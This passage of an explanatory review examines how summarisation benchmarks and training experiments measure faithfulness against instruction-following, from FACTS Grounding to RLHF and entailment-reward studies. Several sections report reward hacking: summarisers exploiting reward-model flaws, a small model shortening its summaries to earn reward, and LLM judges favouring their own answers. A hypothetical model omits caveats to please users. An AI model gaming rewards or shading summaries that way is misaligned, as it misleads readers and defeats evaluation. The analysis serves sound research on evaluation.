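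Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) separately decide whether the document supports everything in an answer that needs support. A model's score is the average of the three judges' pass rates. The same judges also decide whether the answer addresses the request well enough. An answer is ineligible only if all three reject it, and it then counts as inaccurate even if it is faithful to the document.

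The check is meant to catch answers that avoid errors by saying very little. In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed research report, and the model answers that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. In another, a user asks what caused the Great Depression and is told only that it had many causes. A similar summary of the asthma trial would be "A study had some results." The table shows scores before and after the check for some of the nine models.

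| Model | Faithfulness only | After the eligibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the drop as 1–5%, although the published averages fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this change means little because the two models were only 0.2 points apart before the check and 0.7 after it, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points.

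### How many vague answers the check catches

The small drop might suggest that models rarely dodge a request. It could also mean that the check misses most of the answers that do. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers that already had correct labels, and the published error rates imply 150 "positive" cases and 300 "negative" ones. With the prompts chosen for the benchmark, the judges made these errors:

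| Judge | Positive cases missed | Negative cases wrongly called positive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% |

The paper does not specify whether "positive" means eligible or ineligible, but it almost certainly means ineligible. If it meant eligible, each judge would reject most of the eligible answers. Even if their rejections overlapped as little as possible, all three would reject the same 17% or more of those answers (0.627 + 0.740 + 0.807 − 2). Scores near 80 would then have fallen by about 14 points, unless the judges behaved very differently on the benchmark itself. The scores fell by less than three points.

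On that reading, GPT-4o caught only 19.3% of the ineligible answers. The panel can't have caught more than that, because the rule requires all three judges to agree before an answer is rejected, and it would have caught only about 2% if their decisions were independent. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since a very vague answer is likely to fail with every judge. The rule also means the panel can't have wrongly rejected more than 5.3% of good answers. Jacovi and colleagues chose it to remove the worst answers while keeping the benchmark about faithfulness.

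The drop therefore doesn't measure how often models dodge requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash may have given several times as many inadequate answers as the check removed. But its 2.9-point loss is also small enough that wrongly rejected answers could account for all of it.

The eligibility check also covers only part of instruction-following. All three judges did better in the test when they were given the request without the document, so the benchmark leaves the document out. A judge can still detect a vague answer this way, but it can't detect that a summary of a medical study omits the most serious complication. One prompt in the collection requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. IFEval would fail an answer with four, but the eligibility check might easily pass it, because the judges assess only whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request.

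### Stricter judges and current scores

The judges of faithfulness also made many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on about 400 labelled answers and kept the one with the best macro-F1. The best score was about 70 for all three judges. With those prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly failed 5% of the faithful ones. The corresponding figures were 45% and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 32% and 17% for GPT-4o.

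Judges also tended to favour their own answers, by an average of 3.23%. This is hard to see in the raw scores because some judges are stricter than others. On the public prompts, GPT-4o passed 71.7% of its own answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of them. Averaging over three judges reduces the advantage for a model on the panel to about one point, which is still more than the gap between the top two models.

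In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version of the benchmark as part of a larger set of tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The new judges are better. On a new set of 320 labelled answers, their macro-F1 was about 65, compared with 53 to 60 for the old judges using the original prompt. The new set is apparently harder than the earlier one, on which the old judges scored 70.

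The table gives percentages for some of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. In the parametric test, the model has to answer short factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding (version 2) | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
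| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally faithful to documents, but Gemini 3 Pro answered more than twice as many questions correctly from memory, so a developer can't infer one ability from the other. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test by late March 2026, with 76.2%.

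A score of 76% may be nearer the top of the scale than it appears. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the faithful answers in the labelled set and about 51% of the unfaithful ones, while GPT-5 passed 73% and about 32%. If those rates applied to every model, an always-faithful model would score only about 78% and a never-faithful one about 42%. They clearly don't, because o3 and o4-mini score below 42%. The judges must have rejected more of those models' unfaithful answers, or the eligibility check removed many of them. Still, a model at 76% might have few real errors left, and further gains could come from writing in a style that these two judges are more likely to pass.

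The benchmark also ranks two of the judges' own models. With only two judges, a model that favoured its own answers by 3.23% would add about 1.6 points to its average, enough to change the order of the models scoring between 69% and 70%. Google runs the benchmark and its models led both versions at launch, so outside checks would be valuable, as with Vectara. Researchers can at least rerun the public half of the prompts with other judges.

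Results for o3 elsewhere show how much the definition matters. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranks 37 models and counts any failure to follow instructions, including formatting errors, as a "faithful hallucination". On that part of the test, o3 and GPT-5 both scored 100 out of 100. The broader definition could explain these perfect scores, but so equally could easier tasks. Either way, a buyer who saw only the 100 would get a very different impression of o3 from one who saw its 36.2% on FACTS Grounding.

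### Using summaries to test measures of instruction-following

The eligibility judges had macro-F1 scores of only 55 to 61, lower than the same models' scores for judging faithfulness. Deciding whether an answer does what the user wanted can be harder than checking its faithfulness, at least when a program can't check whether the request was met. *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023) uses summaries to study how well automatic measures judge instruction-following.

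The riSum dataset contains 900 answers to instructions about 100 short documents, including emails, news stories, reviews and forum posts. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document, and three models answered every instruction. At least three people then recorded whether each answer followed its instruction and rated how well it did so from 1 to 5.

The raters agreed moderately on the yes-or-no question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54) but much less on the 1-to-5 scale (0.11). Perhaps people can usually tell whether an answer is adequate but disagree about what makes a 3 or a 4. That is a reason to prefer a pass-or-fail check like the one in FACTS Grounding over a graded score.

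The table shows how well some automatic measures predicted the raters' majority verdict. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Large PaLM 2 judge, average of seven ratings | 0.817 |
| ROUGE, compared with GPT-4's answers | 0.795 |
| Large PaLM 2 judge, explaining each rating | 0.750 |
| Entailment model | 0.719 |
| ROUGE, compared with the large PaLM 2 model's answers | 0.711 |
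| Three copies of the PaLM 2 judge, debating | 0.671 |
| Number of words | 0.422 |

Skopek and colleagues conclude that ROUGE is not effective for this purpose, but their figures support a narrower claim. With GPT-4's answers as references, ROUGE did about as well as the best judge, given standard errors of nearly 0.02. The practical objection is that ROUGE needs a good answer to every request in advance. When a PaLM 2 model wrote the references, ROUGE did clearly worse than asking the same model for a rating.

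The entailment model was built to test whether a source supports a statement, yet it predicted the raters' verdicts on instructions fairly well. Faithfulness and instruction-following evidently overlap when people judge real answers. In one example, an email explains that an agreement will move equipment from one company to another, and the user asks for the agreement's purpose. GPT-3.5 answered that the purpose was not specified. This answer misstates the email and also fails to answer the question, so a benchmark that averages the two qualities would penalise it twice.

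The overlap is only partial, since an AUROC of 0.719 means the entailment model's scores and the raters' judgements differed in many cases. In some of these, the answer must have been faithful to the document but addressed a different question from the one asked. Others may be mistakes by the entailment model. Skopek and colleagues suggest having raters score qualities such as factuality separately, which would show how many cases there are of each kind.

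They also looked for bias towards a judge's own model family. When the PaLM 2 judge and the raters chose entirely different answers as best, the judge's choice included a PaLM answer 72.5% of the time. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because two of the three models were PaLM models and a random choice would pick one about 67% of the time. For ROUGE with PaLM-written references, the figure was 93.1%, which is harder to explain by chance. Models from one family probably phrase things alike, and ROUGE scores are higher when the phrasing is similar.

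### Why a faithfulness score is not an honesty test

o3 scores 36.2% on FACTS Grounding, but the other 63.8% of its answers can't all be counted as lies. Some may have been vague, and the judges will have failed some good ones. The rest each contain at least one statement that the document does not support. As with the 50% summary of the asthma trial, the document and the answer don't show whether the model represented that statement as false.

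A model can even score as faithful by contradicting what it has learned. In the NQ-Swap example, the base version of Llama-2-7b had evidently learned that Jason Marsden voiced Max. The chat version, built from it, probably retained that knowledge but gave the name in the altered passage. The test rightly counts this answer as faithful. The answer isn't dishonest either, because the prompt asked for an answer based on the passage, and an ordinary reader would understand it that way.

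A dishonest summary can also be entirely faithful. Suppose a model summarises the asthma trial and leaves out the investigators' call for larger trials because it has learned that users prefer confident findings. A detector would flag nothing, because the document supports every claim in the summary, and an eligibility judge that had not seen the document couldn't tell that a caveat was missing. The summary would get the same score if the model had left out the caveat only to save space.

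Hong and colleagues observed that models were better at judging whether statements were factual or faithful than at writing ones that were. They connected this with earlier findings that models represent the truth internally better than their output suggests. If so, a model may be able to recognise an error it has just made, but recognising an error when asked about it is different from being aware of it while writing.

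Tests that let a model decline to answer come somewhat closer to measuring honesty. On the parametric test, o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%. Of the questions they did answer, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. GPT-5 was better at holding back answers that would have been wrong. This is useful, and honesty requires something like it, but o3 may have believed its wrong answers. Summarisation gives a model fewer chances to decline, because it has the document and seldom needs to admit ignorance.

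These differences matter when reading developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at its release. A hallucination rate can come from answers the model gave from memory, in which case it measures factuality and has little bearing on summaries. An IFEval score for instruction-following can be high even when the text is full of errors. An honesty score may only measure accuracy unless the card explains how the testers established what the model believed.

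Testers could ask a model many times for a neutral summary of the asthma trial, then ask it in a fresh conversation whether the document supports a 50% reduction in attacks. If it reliably answers no, it can read the figure correctly, and an occasional 50% in a summary looks like a careless mistake. Testers would then repeat the summary request and change only the incentive, for example by mentioning that the reader hopes for good news. If the model now writes 50% much more often, and its errors nearly always favour the drug, carelessness is a poor explanation.

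Even that would not be conclusive, because the hint might have changed how the model interpreted the request. Examining the model's internal values could help, if researchers had shown that those values reveal which figure the model represents as true. The request would also have to make clear that the user wanted an accurate summary. Otherwise the model might have written 50% because it thought it was writing advertising copy, in which case it misunderstood the user rather than tried to deceive them.

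## Experiments that change how the model is trained

In a training experiment, researchers take one model, change part of its training and test it before and after. If nothing else has changed, the training must have caused any difference in scores. A ranking of finished models can't show why one is more faithful than another, because the models differ in size, data, training method and writing style. Hong and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, but different developers had tuned them on different data, so the cause remained unclear. The experiments below test more directly whether training a model to do what people ask makes its summaries more or less faithful.

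### Early preference training

Summarisation was one of the first language tasks on which researchers tried preference training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They first trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate those summaries. People then compared pairs of summaries, about 65,000 pairs in all, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each summary a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

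P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the summariser write summaries with high scores. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

*R* = *r* − β log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models would write that summary. If training makes a summary twenty times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so the penalty is about 3β. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the original to increase the reward.

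People preferred the preference-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the users' summaries. Raters also judged the preference-trained models' summaries more accurate (better supported by the post), although coverage improved most. Longer summaries explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage from preference training.

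Stiennon and colleagues then tested the effect of optimising too heavily for the reward by training several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with different values of β. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores became unreliable once the summariser wrote very different ones.

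Tests of the later reward models revealed flaws that a summariser could learn to exploit. The larger model scored good edits too low when they made a summary shorter. The smaller one usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even though the posts came from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Heavy training on that reward could teach a summariser to add requests for advice that aren't in the post. The larger reward model mostly avoided this mistake, but in 42% of cases it scored a post's title written twice above the title written once, compared with 15% for the smaller one.

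*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes later experiments in which a large reward model replaced the human judges. Overoptimization persisted, although larger reward models and more training data reduced it. This is a small-scale alignment failure, because the developers wanted good summaries but trained the model on a score that only approximated summary quality.

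Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to requests of every kind. They produced InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then using a reward model built from people's rankings of model outputs. Their idea of alignment covers explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the input, the hallucination rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

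In this case, training a model to follow instructions coincided with a large gain in faithfulness. The two figures compare the original model with the finished one, so they can't show how much each stage of training contributed. Because GPT-3 was a base model, some of the improvement could come from the finished model understanding the task better.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that preference training lowered scores on some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, in which a model answers questions about a passage. They called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the loss, and people liked the answers just as much.

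### Two experiments in opposite directions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found a conflict between instruction-following and faithfulness. They used two kinds of training data. The instruction data had about 257,000 examples from four public collections, including conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. The researchers removed examples that came with a document, so that they would not overlap with the other kind. The grounded data consisted of tasks that a model has to answer from a supplied text:

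- summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles;
- full-sentence answers to questions about web passages (MS MARCO);
- short answers copied from a passage (Natural Questions).

They kept three further grounded datasets for testing only.

To measure instruction-following, GPT-4 rated answers to 300 open-ended requests from 1 to 10, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Faithfulness was measured on 1,000 examples from each of the six grounded datasets. SummaC scored the summaries and full-sentence answers. For short answers, a program checked whether the exact words appeared in the passage.

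In the first experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the grounded data and then on the instruction data. In the second, they started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations, and trained it on the grounded data.

| Final stage of training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B on instruction data | Instruction-following | 0.30 | 0.74 |
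| | Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B on grounded data | Instruction-following | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| | Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| | Faithfulness of short answers | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Training for instruction-following reduced faithfulness, and vice versa. The prompts don't explain the loss of faithfulness, because they included an instruction to add no information beyond the passages. A model that had become better at following instructions should, if anything, have followed that one more closely.

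In the first experiment, LLaMA-7B had just learned to answer from documents when the instruction training began, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.55 measures how much of a newly taught skill it lost. The experiment doesn't show that instruction tuning makes an ordinary base model less faithful, and the InstructGPT results suggest that it can make one more faithful.

Answer length explains part of both losses. LLaMA wrote longer answers after instruction tuning, but its faithfulness fell substantially even for answers no longer than the reference answer. Vicuna's answers became shorter in the second experiment. Its instruction-following score fell by 36.8% on a sample of open-ended requests, but by only 22.0% on the requests in that sample where answer length had changed little. If those requests were typical, length accounts for about 40% of the loss in instruction-following.

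In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna was asked for a sentence describing a baby duck. Before grounded training, it wrote about a fluffy creature with webbed feet, waddling after its mother. Afterwards, it wrote that a baby duck is a young duck without its full adult plumage. The second answer still does what the user asked, but a plain answer like this could score lower because the prompt for the GPT-4 judge mentioned creativity, depth and detail as well as relevance and accuracy.

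In the other example, LLaMA had to summarise directions for drawing a spider's web. Before instruction tuning, its summary described drawing a cross and then a spider, which comes from the text but leaves out most of the web. After tuning, it called the text an easy tutorial and a great way to practise drawing. The source makes neither claim, and a reader could not draw a web from the new summary, so the model became both less faithful and worse at the task.

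The faithfulness scores have a similar problem. A correct short answer written as a full sentence scored zero unless the passage contained that exact wording, so Vicuna's 0.10 on short answers doesn't mean that 90% of them were false. Wu and colleagues note that Vicuna didn't follow their template at first, and much of the rise to 0.92 probably came from better instruction-following. SummaC also seems to rely partly on shared words, so a more conversational style could have lowered LLaMA's score even where its statements were correct.

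### How RESET combines the two

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. The simple one was to train Vicuna on a mixture of instruction and grounded data. The other, which they call RESET, starts from that mixed model and has four more steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of a random set of training requests, using different settings for how much its word choices vary.
2. Automatic judges score each answer. The total is the score for task performance plus twice the score for instruction-following or faithfulness, depending on the type of request.
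3. The researchers keep the best answer to each request, 2,000 from each of four datasets.
4. They train the mixed model on these 8,000 answers for one more pass, making only small changes to it.

A second version, RESET-S, samples twice as many answers but keeps only 2,000 examples in total. It also uses ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to judge instruction-following.

| Vicuna-7B after | Faithfulness, summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness, short answers | Instruction-following |
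|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data and RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data and RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(The individual scores behind the 0.85 average 0.88, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

Grounded training had lowered Vicuna's instruction-following score by 0.30. Mixing the data recovered 0.26 (87%) of the loss and kept almost all of the gain in faithfulness. RESET raised the recovery to 90% and RESET-S to 93%. The researchers describe mixing as a strong but sub-optimal baseline. RESET improved on it mainly in faithfulness.

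That contribution is uncertain because the researchers used the same measures to choose the training answers and to score the finished model. They tested the model on new datasets, which shows that the gain extends to other documents, but they acknowledge that the model may have overfitted to the measures. If SummaC gives higher scores to copied wording, training on the answers with the highest SummaC scores would teach the model to copy more, and its score would rise partly because of the copying.

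### Rewarding entailment directly

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded only faithfulness, whereas preference training rewards whatever people like about a summary. They first trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, to imitate the journalists' summaries in the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had studied. Those summaries often add facts that aren't in the article. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward based on an entailment model's log-probability that the article supports the summary. A penalty again kept the summariser close to its starting point.

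Another model, trained for comparison, used only the 60% of examples that the entailment model accepted. Raters judged summaries of 100 articles, with three people rating each. The human figures below are the percentages of "yes" answers.

| | Imitation | Imitation, filtered data | Reward, strong penalty | Reward, light penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts the summary (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
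| Article supports the summary, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Covers the main points, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise, according to people (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

A light penalty doubled the share of summaries that people considered faithful. Removing bad training examples helped much less, with a four-point gain that is within the margin of error. The light-penalty summaries were 18% shorter than those of the imitation model, but people thought they covered the important points better.

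The summaries did lose detail, however. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's verdict changed as training with the strong penalty progressed. In 27 the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a vaguer description. In one case, "landing in Florida" became "returning to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts, which is probably harmless. Another summary still reported that two people had been arrested but no longer included that it was on suspicion of manslaughter, which a reader would want to know.

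The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, learned to earn the reward by writing summaries half as long as the journalists'. Under the same settings, summaries from the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed in length. The entailment score improved for all three, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the smallest model's shortening.

The entailment model's mistakes also limited what the training could achieve. Before training with the light penalty, the entailment model rejected 36% of summaries and people rejected 73%, so it caught at most about half of the faulty ones. Afterwards, it rejected only about 5% and people rejected 43%, so it missed at least about seven in eight. The training had removed many of the errors that the entailment model could detect, and most of those left were ones it could not. An entailment model used as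 a reward is therefore a poor choice for measuring the result.

Most of the remaining errors were small additions. Roit and colleagues inspected 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found 28 with details such as names, numbers or job titles that weren't in the article. One correctly described a man as an ambassador, but the article didn't mention his job. The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries, just as LLM judges often accept additions that match facts learned in training.

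The researchers also compared their method with training on human preferences. On Reddit posts, 99.4% of their trained model's summaries passed their entailment model's check, compared with 94.6% for the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model from Stiennon and colleagues and 94.1% for the researchers' own imitation-only model. The preference-trained model's summaries were about a third longer than the imitation-only model's. This comparison shows no sign that training on human preferences made summaries less faithful, although the two teams started from different models.

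### Training on planted errors

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Training makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was under the original model. The better answer was a reference summary, and the worse one was a copy in which language models had replaced names and other details with false ones and rewritten one or more sentences to include baseless information.

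The researchers further trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in four sizes. GPT-4o then split each summary into statements and calculated the share that the source supported. It also rated each summary's completeness from 1 to 5.

| Parameters | Faithfulness before | After imitation only | After preference training | Completeness before | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
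| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

In a fuller version of the results, the smallest model's first two faithfulness scores are 0.74 and 0.75. Its final score has a standard deviation of 0.04, so even its gain is uncertain.

Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference training helps small models most, and its advantage over imitation does disappear at 3 billion parameters. But the test may be too easy for the larger models. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's scoring, summaries that people had labelled free of hallucination averaged only 0.97, so a model that already scores 0.95 or 0.96 has little room to improve.

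The design of the planted errors also seemed to matter. The smallest model scored 0.71 when trained on swapped details alone and 0.77 when one rewritten sentence was added. Adding heavily rewritten summaries to the training data lowered the score to 0.74. The researchers suggest that when the two summaries differ too much in style, the model learns the style instead of the difference in faithfulness. Chance could explain some of these differences because the scores are close.

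The team also trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from a model's internal values, including how much the model attended to the source while writing. On each model's own summaries, the classifier's F1 score was 0.81 for the smallest model and 0.56 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Flagging every summary as hallucinated would have scored 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.47 for the larger one, because 76 of the smallest model's 100 test summaries counted as hallucinated, compared with 31 of the larger model's. The results therefore don't show that small models have a better internal record of their errors, although the researchers took them to mean that small models are very good at detecting their own hallucinations.

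Completeness stayed about the same or improved as faithfulness rose. But the researchers tested the models only on summarisation. When Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna on grounded tasks, its summaries also improved, but its responses to other kinds of requests got worse.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Wu and colleagues found losses in both directions, even after controlling for length, which is the best evidence for a real conflict. A plausible reason is that training on conversations rewards detailed, lively answers, which often draw on a model's general knowledge, while a faithful summary must leave that knowledge out. Even the model trained on mixed data scored slightly below the best specialist in both faithfulness (0.80 against 0.82) and instruction-following (0.75 against 0.79). A small model may also have less capacity to learn both habits and when to use each.

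The other explanation is that the models lost skills that their new training data did not exercise. The researchers had removed tasks with a document from the first experiment's instruction data, so few if any remained, and the second experiment's grounded data contained no open-ended requests. Mixing the two kinds of data repaired most of the damage in a model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues had similar success when they mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's preference training. About 7% of the requests in their data were also for summaries or for answers from a supplied text, and InstructGPT was more faithful than GPT-3.

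Forgetting explains more of the evidence than a fundamental conflict between instruction-following and faithfulness does. If there were such a conflict, training on mixed data should have produced results well below those of each specialist, but it didn't. The two goals also don't conflict in principle when the user asks for a summary based only on the document. The trade-off in *Dancing in Chains* therefore seems to come mainly from one-sided training data, and is made larger by measures that partly reward style.

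It is harder to tell whether small models lose more faithfulness. Wu and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters. InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion, but its data and training method were also different, so its better result can't be attributed to size. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model on instruction data with 0%, 5% or 20% grounded examples. People would label the summaries, and a test such as IFEval would measure instruction-following separately from style. If size were the main cause, the loss of faithfulness without grounded examples would shrink steadily as model size increased.

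The conflict between faithfulness and detail is likely to last longer. Lowering the reward for any unsupported statement favours summaries with fewer statements, whatever the size of the model. The larger models in the experiments by Roit and colleagues didn't collapse like the smallest one, but they still wrote less when the penalty was light. Developers can counter this by also rewarding completeness, provided they measure it against the document.

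## Experiments that change the instructions

Most people who want a more faithful summary can't retrain the model, but they can reword the request. Researchers can measure the effect of rewording by changing the instructions while keeping the model and documents fixed.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models' summaries of scientific papers state broader conclusions than the papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full clinical articles.

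Two experts read the abstracts, articles and summaries and looked for three kinds of generalisation in the reported results:

- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- any other result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied;
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment.

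The researchers classed a text with at least one of these as generalised and any other text as restricted. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. An overgeneralisation is a conclusion broader than the one in the source. The researchers did not assess whether the broader claim was true, so they measured faithfulness, not factuality.

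The study used three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt asked the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. The accuracy prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table covers the six models tested with all three prompts. It gives the percentage of their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

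| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across all the abstracts, summaries by five of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to generalise. The paper counts a sixth, ChatGPT-4.5, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the corrected threshold of 0.025. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. With the simple prompt, the share for Llama rose from 51% in version 2 to 89% in version 3.3.

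These percentages depend heavily on verb tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that reports every result in the past tense can hardly count as generalised. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalisation equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for every combination of model and prompt. A summary of the asthma trial would therefore count as generalised whether it stated that the drug "reduces attacks by 15% in adults with mild asthma", which would badly mislead few readers, or that "the drug prevents asthma attacks". The percentages measure how often models widen a claim, and only some of those summaries would lead a doctor to the wrong decision.

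### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. These human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalisations (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

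An odds ratio is easy to misread because, when an event is common, it is much larger than the ratio of the percentages. The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't, so a 20% share has odds of 0.25 and an 89% share has odds of about 8. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts as 39 times more likely to generalise, but on the medical abstracts the share rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. The comparison with human writers needs the same caution, which Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* omitted when it repeated "five times more likely".

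The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it left out Claude, the family that generalised least. Results also varied widely between models. DeepSeek's odds of generalising were about 29 times those of the human writers, while GPT-4 Turbo's were about twice those of the human writers, which was not a significant difference after correction. Expert summaries for doctors are also a demanding standard, since other writers, such as university press offices, have more reason to exaggerate.

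### Asking for accuracy

Models generalised more often when asked for accuracy than when given the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, p = 0.020). The paper describes generalisation as about twice as likely, but the average share of summaries containing it rose from 52.5% to 64.3% across the six models in the table, which is about 1.2 times as high. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that rise, and without it the average rises by only six percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 31% to 24%, though a difference of seven summaries could be chance.

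Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may be like people who can't avoid thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they acknowledge that this is untested. There are simpler possible explanations. The prompt did not mention scope or tense, so a model could reasonably treat "the drug reduces attacks" as an accurate account of a trial in which it did. The new wording may also have led some models to write longer summaries. A longer summary reports more results, any one of which can make the whole summary count as generalised, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

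The result shows that a request for accuracy can fail, and that its effect can differ from model to model. Only one accuracy prompt was tested, so other requests for accuracy may not backfire.

Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a larger effect than the wording of the instructions. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, although only 400 of the summaries used the lower setting. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change the temperature.

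### Why an overgeneralised sentence can pass an entailment check

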